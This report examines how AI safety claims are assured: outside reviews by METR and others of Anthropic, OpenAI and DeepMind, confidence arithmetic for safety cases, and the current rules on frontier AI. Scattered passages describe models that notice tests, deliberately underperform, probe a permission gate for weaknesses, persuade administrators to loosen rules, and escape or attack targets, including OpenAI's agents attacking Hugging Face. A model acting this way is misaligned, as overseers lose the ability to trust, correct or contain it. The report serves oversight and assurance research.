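The most direct way to find out whether test results carry over is to predict how often a behaviour will occur in deployment, then count how often it does. OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious flags in about 54,000 tasks. If the same monitor examined as many comparable tasks from real use and raised 70 or more serious flags, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the predictions held for several models in a row, including ones that often mention tests, people would have good reason to trust the method for that kind of misbehaviour. A single company could do this with data it already collects, and the result would be much more convincing if the company published its prediction first.

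The hospital group could run a small version in its first clinic by mixing simulated tasks in with the real ones and pairing each simulated task with a similar real one. If the agent asked for approval in 98% of the simulated tasks but only 90% of the matching real ones, it would be treating them differently, even if it never mentioned being tested. The group would then have to discount all the earlier results.

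Neither comparison can directly check a rate of one in ten million. They would show whether ordinary misbehaviour carries over to deployment, but the group would have to assume that the rarest kind does too, since an agent waiting for one exceptional opportunity to misbehave would pass both comparisons.

To test the single-chance argument, developers could keep a public record of every serious failure and whether anyone had already seen a milder version in a weaker model. If nearly all the failures had a milder precedent, and the fixes also worked in situations the developer hadn't tested, that would strongly support the gradual view. A serious new kind of failure with no earlier sign would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares. The record could never include the failure they worry about most, so some disagreement would remain even after many years of good results.

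## Do outside reviewers find faults, and do their findings count?

Developers run most of the safety tests on their own models and decide what the results mean. Since 2025, some have let outsiders check their work. In an early experiment, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's released models. METR, the nonprofit that now has staff inside Anthropic, has done many of the reviews since then. There are now enough reviews to see what outsiders find and how companies respond.

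### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic published a trial risk report in October 2025 as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

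METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly supports Anthropic's conclusion. METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, then asked for further evidence and got it. The two disagreed mainly about what the model Claude Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that this didn't cover simple reasoning, such as noticing a test, so Anthropic may have been overconfident about its monitoring. Both documents went through several revisions as the two sides talked, which probably improved them but makes it harder to tell from the final versions what METR caught.

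METR avoided this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the version it first received, dated 11 February, and a revised version dated 3 March, and recommended that readers use the first review. It disagreed mainly about how likely Anthropic's alignment assessment was to catch any misaligned behaviour. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

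METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It admitted, however, that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably use such evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release the model. Unlike a reviewer who sees only what the developer hands over, METR also had a further check in its own measurements of earlier Claude models, which had given it an impression of how readily such models cheat (METR, 2026).

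METR's review from May 2026 is the harshest of these. It covers a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was too small and poorly framed, and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which would be 5% of the result in a survey of 20 people. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

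METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. METR agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the risk without demonstrating it, which a safety case is supposed to do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, so an ordinary reader could have checked even less of it than METR could.

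Anthropic responded with changes to documents. It sent METR the revised Opus 4.6 report within three weeks, and METR expected it to correct the February report in line with METR's second review. When Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk, it cited the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although METR had warned months earlier that the company's tests might be missing things.

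### What private evidence revealed

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

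For the section on automated research, METR had far more to work with. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. The speed at which models improve determines how soon a safety case goes out of date, though it doesn't measure alignment.

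The team's main estimate was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate, though Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they weren't unanimous. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Scores from unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

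METR also found that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

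This is the best example so far of what access can achieve, because nobody could have found the difference from the public text. But the review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check it. METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what the evidence was.

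Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, and it would apply to any company that discovered a quicker way to build dangerous systems. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement but still far less open than the criticism that cryptographers practise.

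### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
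2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the second is easier to support than it looks. If Google DeepMind is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks awareness, and these judgements are independent, the company can be 96% sure that the model lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately underperformed could do badly on both sets of tests, so the judgements may not be independent. Google DeepMind offered no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

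*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* made that criticism in April 2026. Six outside reviewers had each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

They argued against the first premise by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, which cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change to a powerful system got past the ordinary checks and caused the damage without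 any need for stealth.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But the premise is a general claim, so one good counter-example refutes it, and CrowdStrike is one. It is also relevant to the hospital group, whose server agent installs updates every day.

The reviewers then weighed the test results and found moderate support for the claim that the model couldn't do the stealth tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They gave the same ratings for situational awareness. The two people who did this work found the exercise useful but thought the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

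More basic information was missing from the published case. Google DeepMind said that the case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything or had written it only as research. They wrote that if they had been in closer contact with the company, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

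Some of the reviewers' complaints are less serious. Several are about breaches of the rules for laying out such arguments, and one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped design the Assurance 2.0 method. The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for being unusually explicit, and worried that published criticism would discourage other companies from sharing their safety cases. That is a real danger, because companies can avoid such reviews by publishing nothing.

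### Comparing several companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Except where the report notes it, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The assessment worked better than the later study at Anthropic as a way of making evidence public.

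METR warned that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had described a slightly different event but was clearly right about the general risk, and its warning did not prevent the attack.

Other outsiders grade companies on their safety practices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its highest overall grade to Anthropic. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. In the same month OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its tests. A company can run many tests in an environment that agents can escape. Such grades may put pressure on the worst companies, but they are weak evidence of whether a particular system is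 safe.

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of review, an investigation after the fact. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

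METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also tested closer access to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had company escorts and used devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected safeguards in use.

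This is the clearest case of a review leading to a repair. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the work ended. The reviewers had also agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary, and they were not free to say what it had removed. Keeping the details of a security flaw secret is sensible, but preventing reviewers from disclosing that the company has cut something is much harder to justify.

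### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies, when working out the terms, had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

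Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models' networks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team works separately from METR colleagues who are on other Anthropic projects.

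Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will get less. The company has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish anything. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the part of the August report about chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares these with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

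| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
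| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most ambitious task. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months, about six times the effort that went into the review of Google DeepMind's safety case. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

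Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm the story. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo's right to report a refusal is valuable. But OpenAI can also withhold information on security or commercial grounds, and if it withholds the logs, readers will learn only that it declined to confirm something.

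Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and calls the four organisations good choices, but thinks the agreements plainly fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, where much informal discussion of problems probably takes place, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but they know from experience what an employee can see. OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

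OpenAI replies that the access is deep and that this is only the first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to a voluntary accord with the White House that called for independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy that accord, but Altman promised more. On the published terms, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its own promise.

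No report from the embedded evaluators at either company appears to have come out yet. McCandlish described METR's November study of Anthropic, which could easily be mistaken for one, as separate work that began well before the September pledges. It's too early to say whether embedding works, and the first real test will be a report with a finding that the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

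### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't replace them.

Money is less of a problem in METR's case. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. But METR can't do this work without access, which the companies can withdraw. There is little sign so far that this risk has silenced it, since it has published several unwelcome findings and still has its desks at Anthropic.

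Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially. One of its partners, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have trouble presenting an audit as independent, though neither fact shows that anyone's judgement is biased.

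There is also a trade-off between independence and access. The people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked from a published document and lacked most of the information they wanted. METR has had far better information at Anthropic, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and decided how much of the evidence to release.

### Whether a bad review stops anything

Most of these reviews came too late to affect a release. METR's first review at Anthropic covered models it had already deployed, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks before METR published its verdict. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case appeared ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), however, records that METR assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the company released it.

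None of these reviews seems to have stopped a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Twenty-five days after METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic postponed its next training run. The report may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

This is weaker evidence against outside review than it might seem. METR disputed part of Anthropic's case in its reviews of the pilot report, the Opus 4.6 report and both sections on automated research, but it agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. If METR was right, nothing needed to be stopped. Reviewers' findings did lead Anthropic to revise drafts and OpenAI to make repairs. Nobody yet knows what a company would do if a reviewer it had chosen said the risk was too high a week before launch, with a rival close behind. Since companies don't have to accept reviewers'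 conclusions, a promise to wait for the report and answer it in public would be more useful than adding a few more reviewers.

### A review the hospital group could use

The hospital group is in a stronger position than METR because it can refuse to install the server agent. Its contract could require a report from its panel before installation and allow the panel to interview any engineer willing to talk. The developer could correct factual errors, but the group would receive the report before and after those corrections, as METR's readers did for Opus 4.6. The panel would also retest every repair, which METR and Redwood had not done at OpenAI.

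The group could also estimate how many faults the panel has missed, with a method that ecologists use to count fish. It would split the panel into two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose the first team finds ten faults and the second finds eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all faults. If its eight faults are about 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain.

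The estimate assumes that the teams are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find. Some faults are hard for any team to find, so the true number is probably higher. But the overlap is still informative. If the two lists had only one fault in common, the same calculation would give a total of 80, and the group would have good reason to postpone installation even if the developer had already repaired all 17 faults the panel knew about.

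## How much confidence does combined evidence give?

Proof, tests and review each leave the hospital group with some doubt about the server agent. If each kind of evidence has a one-in-100 chance of missing a dangerous fault, and they miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. That figure can be badly wrong if they don't miss faults independently.

The safety record of commercial aircraft suggests that combining evidence can work. Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that Butler and Finelli considered, yet regulators certify airliners, and the record supports their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that nobody tests an aircraft system "in the absence of other information". It is much harder to say how much confidence the other information adds.

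### A tested part and a possibly perfect part

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is legitimate. It came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in a critical way.

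In the hospital, the agent is the complicated part and the permission gate is the simple one. Suppose the gate's job is to stop every severe action, and it sends restored backups to a separate disk so that they can't overwrite anything. A severe action then happens only if the agent attempts one and the gate lets it through. Let a be the probability that the agent attempts a severe action in a given task, and b the probability that the gate is imperfect. A perfect gate stops every attempt. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect one, which is that it stops none. Therefore

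P(severe action) ≤ P(the agent attempts one and the gate is imperfect) = a × b.

The last step requires that the agent be equally likely to attempt a severe action in this task whether or not the gate has a flaw.

If 30,000 tests produce no attempt, the rule of three puts the attempt rate, a, below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the gate doesn't work, multiplying the two figures gives one in ten million. This meets the target without the 30 million tests the developer would otherwise need. The testers must count every attempt, including those the gate blocks.

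The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement, and it has to cover mistakes in the gate's rules as well as in its code. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly checked software, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing them. If the figure were one in 100, the developer would need 300,000 tests. Each figure is also uncertain, and Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the group is 95% confident in the figure for the agent and 90% confident in the figure for the gate, it can be 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

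The product averages two very different possibilities. There is a 99.9% chance that the gate is perfect and no severe action happens, and a 0.1% chance that severe actions happen up to 100 times a year. The average is 0.1 a year, the same as for an agent that is known to fail once in ten million tasks. But the chance of at least one severe action in a year is about 0.1% with the gate, compared with 9.5% for that agent, so the hospital group should prefer the gate. A regulator might be less comfortable if 1,000 hospital groups used the same gate, because one flaw would expose them all.

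A second AI model can't replace the gate in this calculation. Suppose two AI monitors each miss one severe action in 1,000, but all the misses come from the hardest 1% of cases, where each monitor misses one in ten. Both then miss the same action in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their average miss rates. A perfect gate avoids this problem because it handles the hard cases too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore limit the result to special cases in which the second part is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

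### An agent that notices the flaw

In a reactor, a fault in the hard-wired backup doesn't make the main software more likely to fail. But an AI agent can read the gate's error messages, try variations on a command and work out where the gate is weak. If the agent misbehaves only after finding a weakness, its misconduct and the gate's flaw are no longer independent.

Suppose the agent behaves well until it finds a way through the gate, then takes a severe action in one task in 100. The copy of the network used for testing has no way through, so the agent passes all 30,000 tests. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the real gate has a flaw the agent can find, the overall rate of severe actions is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. If the agent took a severe action in every task after finding the flaw, the rate would be one in 1,000, and the tests would have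 done nothing to lower it.

This worry is realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked OpenAI's planted target in more than half of its runs. The multiplication works for an agent that makes occasional mistakes but not for one that looks for weaknesses, which is the kind the gate is mainly meant for.

Testers can partly repair the argument by leaving various holes in a copy of the gate and counting how often the agent uses one. If the agent used none in 30,000 tests, the bound would hold again for similar holes, provided the agent didn't recognise the tests. The bound still wouldn't cover any kind of hole that the agent can find but the testers can't think of.

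### When a second line of evidence lowers confidence

Specialists call separate lines of evidence for the same claim the legs of an argument. Work by Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) and Littlewood and Wright (2007) found that a second leg may add little confidence if it shares assumptions with the first, and can lower confidence even when its own result is entirely favourable.

A second leg of an argument may add little confidence because it may remove the same doubts as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two legs that each provide 49% confidence. Together they provide 74% if they remove doubts independently, 49% if they remove exactly the same doubts, and 98% if they remove entirely different ones.

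In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. This seems too harsh if independence is the only worry, because the test results would still support 95% confidence even if the analysis added nothing.

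A good result can lower confidence when it casts doubt on a shared assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the server agent is safe, and a 10% chance that the program that marks its tests is broken and reports no alarms whatever happens. When the program works, a safe agent sets off so many false alarms that it gets through a batch of tests without any alarm only 40% of the time. An unsafe agent does so 2% of the time.

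After one batch without an alarm, the probability that the agent is safe is

(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1) / [(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1)] ≈ 80%.

The testers then run a different kind of batch, mark it with the same program, and again get no alarms. This squares the 0.4 and 0.02 in the formula, and the probability that the agent is safe falls to 71%. A working marking program would so rarely give two results without alarms that the program is now more likely to be broken than not. If the testers had marked the second batch with a separately written program, with its own 10% chance of being broken, the probability that the agent is safe would have risen to 94%.

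Developers can therefore gain more from checking a shared tool than from running another round of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby model this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. In their example, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the standard used to judge the results may be wrong. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against lowers this to 13%. They invented the probabilities, but the example shows which assumption is worth checking first.

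### Errors in the argument itself

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument about the gate is unsound, and that the agent's true rate would then be one in 10,000, the most that the tests allow. The overall rate is

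0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶,

about eleven times the claimed one in ten million. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A better proof about the gate's code would hardly help, because even if the claimed rate were zero, the overall rate would still be one in a million. In effect, the group's doubt about the gate was about one in 90 all along.

An estimate of 1% for the chance that the argument is wrong may well be too low. Critics broke three of the 15 designs in the third round of NIST's post-quantum competition, and METR found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, as METR believed in that case, so an error would not always mean that the agent is dangerous. But a developer who claims a risk of one in ten million ought to explain why the argument is so unlikely to be wrong.

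More tests can compensate for a doubtful argument about the gate. With about 330,000 clean tests, the agent's own rate would be below one in 110,000, and the overall rate would be back at one in ten million. That is eleven times as many tests as before but only about a ninetieth of the 30 million needed without a gate, so combining evidence greatly reduces the testing needed even after allowing for this error. But if the same error also spoils the tests, for example because the agent recognises them, extra tests won't help.

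### Assumptions that proof, tests and review share

Littlewood and Rushby describe a February 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 that shows how one mistaken idea can defeat two safeguards. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that appeared healthier was in control, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent unit also monitored the fuel levels, but the plane's warning computer ignored that unit's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The engineers' misjudgment of what counts as a healthy computer affected both the controls and the warning.

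The evidence about the server agent could share assumptions in the same way:

| Shared assumption | What happens if it is wrong | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| The list of severe actions is complete | The proof, the tests and the reviewers all miss the same harm | Nurses and outside engineers write their own list before seeing the developer's |
| The developer's map of the network is correct | The proof leaves out a route, and so does the test copy that the reviewers examine | Engineers scan the real network |
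| The program that marks the tests works | Failures look like passes, and reviewers read the same false logs | Testers plant known violations |
| The AI model that helps with all three is reliable | The same blind spot affects the proof, the marking and the review | People or another company's model do one of the three |

In Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, all the tests depended on the theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. One premise of this theory was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The company described its support for that premise as "threat modelling and examples", but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the published case contained no formal threat model or worked examples. If the theory is wrong, better tests of the same two abilities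 won't support the conclusion.

The reviewers also lacked the company's hazard analysis and a description of the system, so they couldn't tell whether the case covered the model's tools, memory and safeguards. They worked out their own routes to harm, and recommend that other reviewers do the same and compare the results with the developer's. In one route, a current model weakens the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the damage. For example, one version of the server agent could persuade an administrator to loosen a rule, and the next version could take advantage of the change. A safety case that covers one version at a time could easily miss this.

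To allow for shared faults, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to their product, making the bound roughly C + a × b. The recommended practice in the British nuclear industry is to set C no lower than one in 100,000. With that value, the server agent's bound is about 100 times the target, however good the gate and the tests are. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, because it is calculated as if a shared fault makes the system fail every time. Littlewood and Rushby think C could plausibly be as low as one in ten million, but adding even that would double the agent's figure.

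### Whether to put a number on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that numbers let a team compare sound arguments that rest on very different amounts of evidence, which a logical check cannot do. The team can also use numbers to find an argument's weakest part and decide how much less evidence a less dangerous system needs. For example, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that shutdown software was faulty and asked for enough testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the software had no dangerous fault, a tenth of the testing would have supported the same overall rate.

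Numbers can also prevent misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which Bloomfield and Rushby say contributed to the failure. But numbers can mislead too, as in their example of the space shuttle Challenger. Before it broke up, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

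Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and showed, by altering the inventors' examples, that every one could give implausible results. In one case, they cut the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%, and the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method erred in the other direction by multiplying confidence upwards through the argument. A case with four levels and 256 pieces of evidence, each 99% certain, got only 7% confidence in its conclusion. They thought this much too low for aircraft, whose control systems repeat their calculations many times a second and so correct small errors. The server agent benefits less from such correction, because its next command won't restore an erased record.

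By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended that method for general use. The right calculation, they now say, depends on how the parts of an argument support each other. They show how much this matters with three claims that have confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
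| All must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| They remove the same doubts | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently | 99.7% |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, so a single confidence figure means little unless the developer also states its assumptions about dependence.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) found that people who work with safety cases doubt that a careful judgement can be reduced to a number. One barrier it recorded was "confidence in confidence", the problem of knowing whether to trust the assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* nevertheless calculated confidence in a claim that a company would take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. It put confidence at 48% for detecting a new kind of attack in time, 81% for then updating the safety case and 56% for then removing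 the system, which gives 22% when multiplied. The exact figure is doubtful, but a team with these estimates should probably start with detection, where confidence is lowest.

It seems best to use the numbers for comparisons like this and to distrust the total. In the calculation with a 1% chance of an unsound argument, halving that chance lowers the server agent's overall rate by about 45%, while halving the remaining doubt about the gate lowers it by less than 5%. The hospital group should therefore pay a second team to look for missing hazards before it pays for more work on the proof, even if it believes neither rate.

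## How strict the standard should be, and what laws and companies require

The hospital group set its own limit of one severe action in ten million tasks. The main laws and company policies on frontier AI set no numerical limit on how often a system may misbehave, and none requires a mathematical proof. They rely on tests, written explanations and outside auditors, and mostly let the developer decide whether the evidence is good enough.

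### The laws in December 2026

The table sets out the main rules for frontier models in Europe and the United States. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Evidence it calls for | Who judges the evidence | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Tests, a risk assessment and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | The developer, then the European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
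| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A published safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The developer, though the attorney general can act if it breaks its own rules | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and prompt incident reports | The developer, with oversight by a state office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
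| White House Accord | Internal controls, checked by an internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's own board | No legal penalty |

The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company does so. The company records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. For the server agent, one such condition might be the hospital group connecting it to a new kind of medical device. The Code also calls for an independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

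The developer still decides what "acceptable" means. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, such as finding serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a new tier. As a precaution, it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. But its tiers for loss of control, the category closest to alignment, are mostly "exploratory" and may change substantially.

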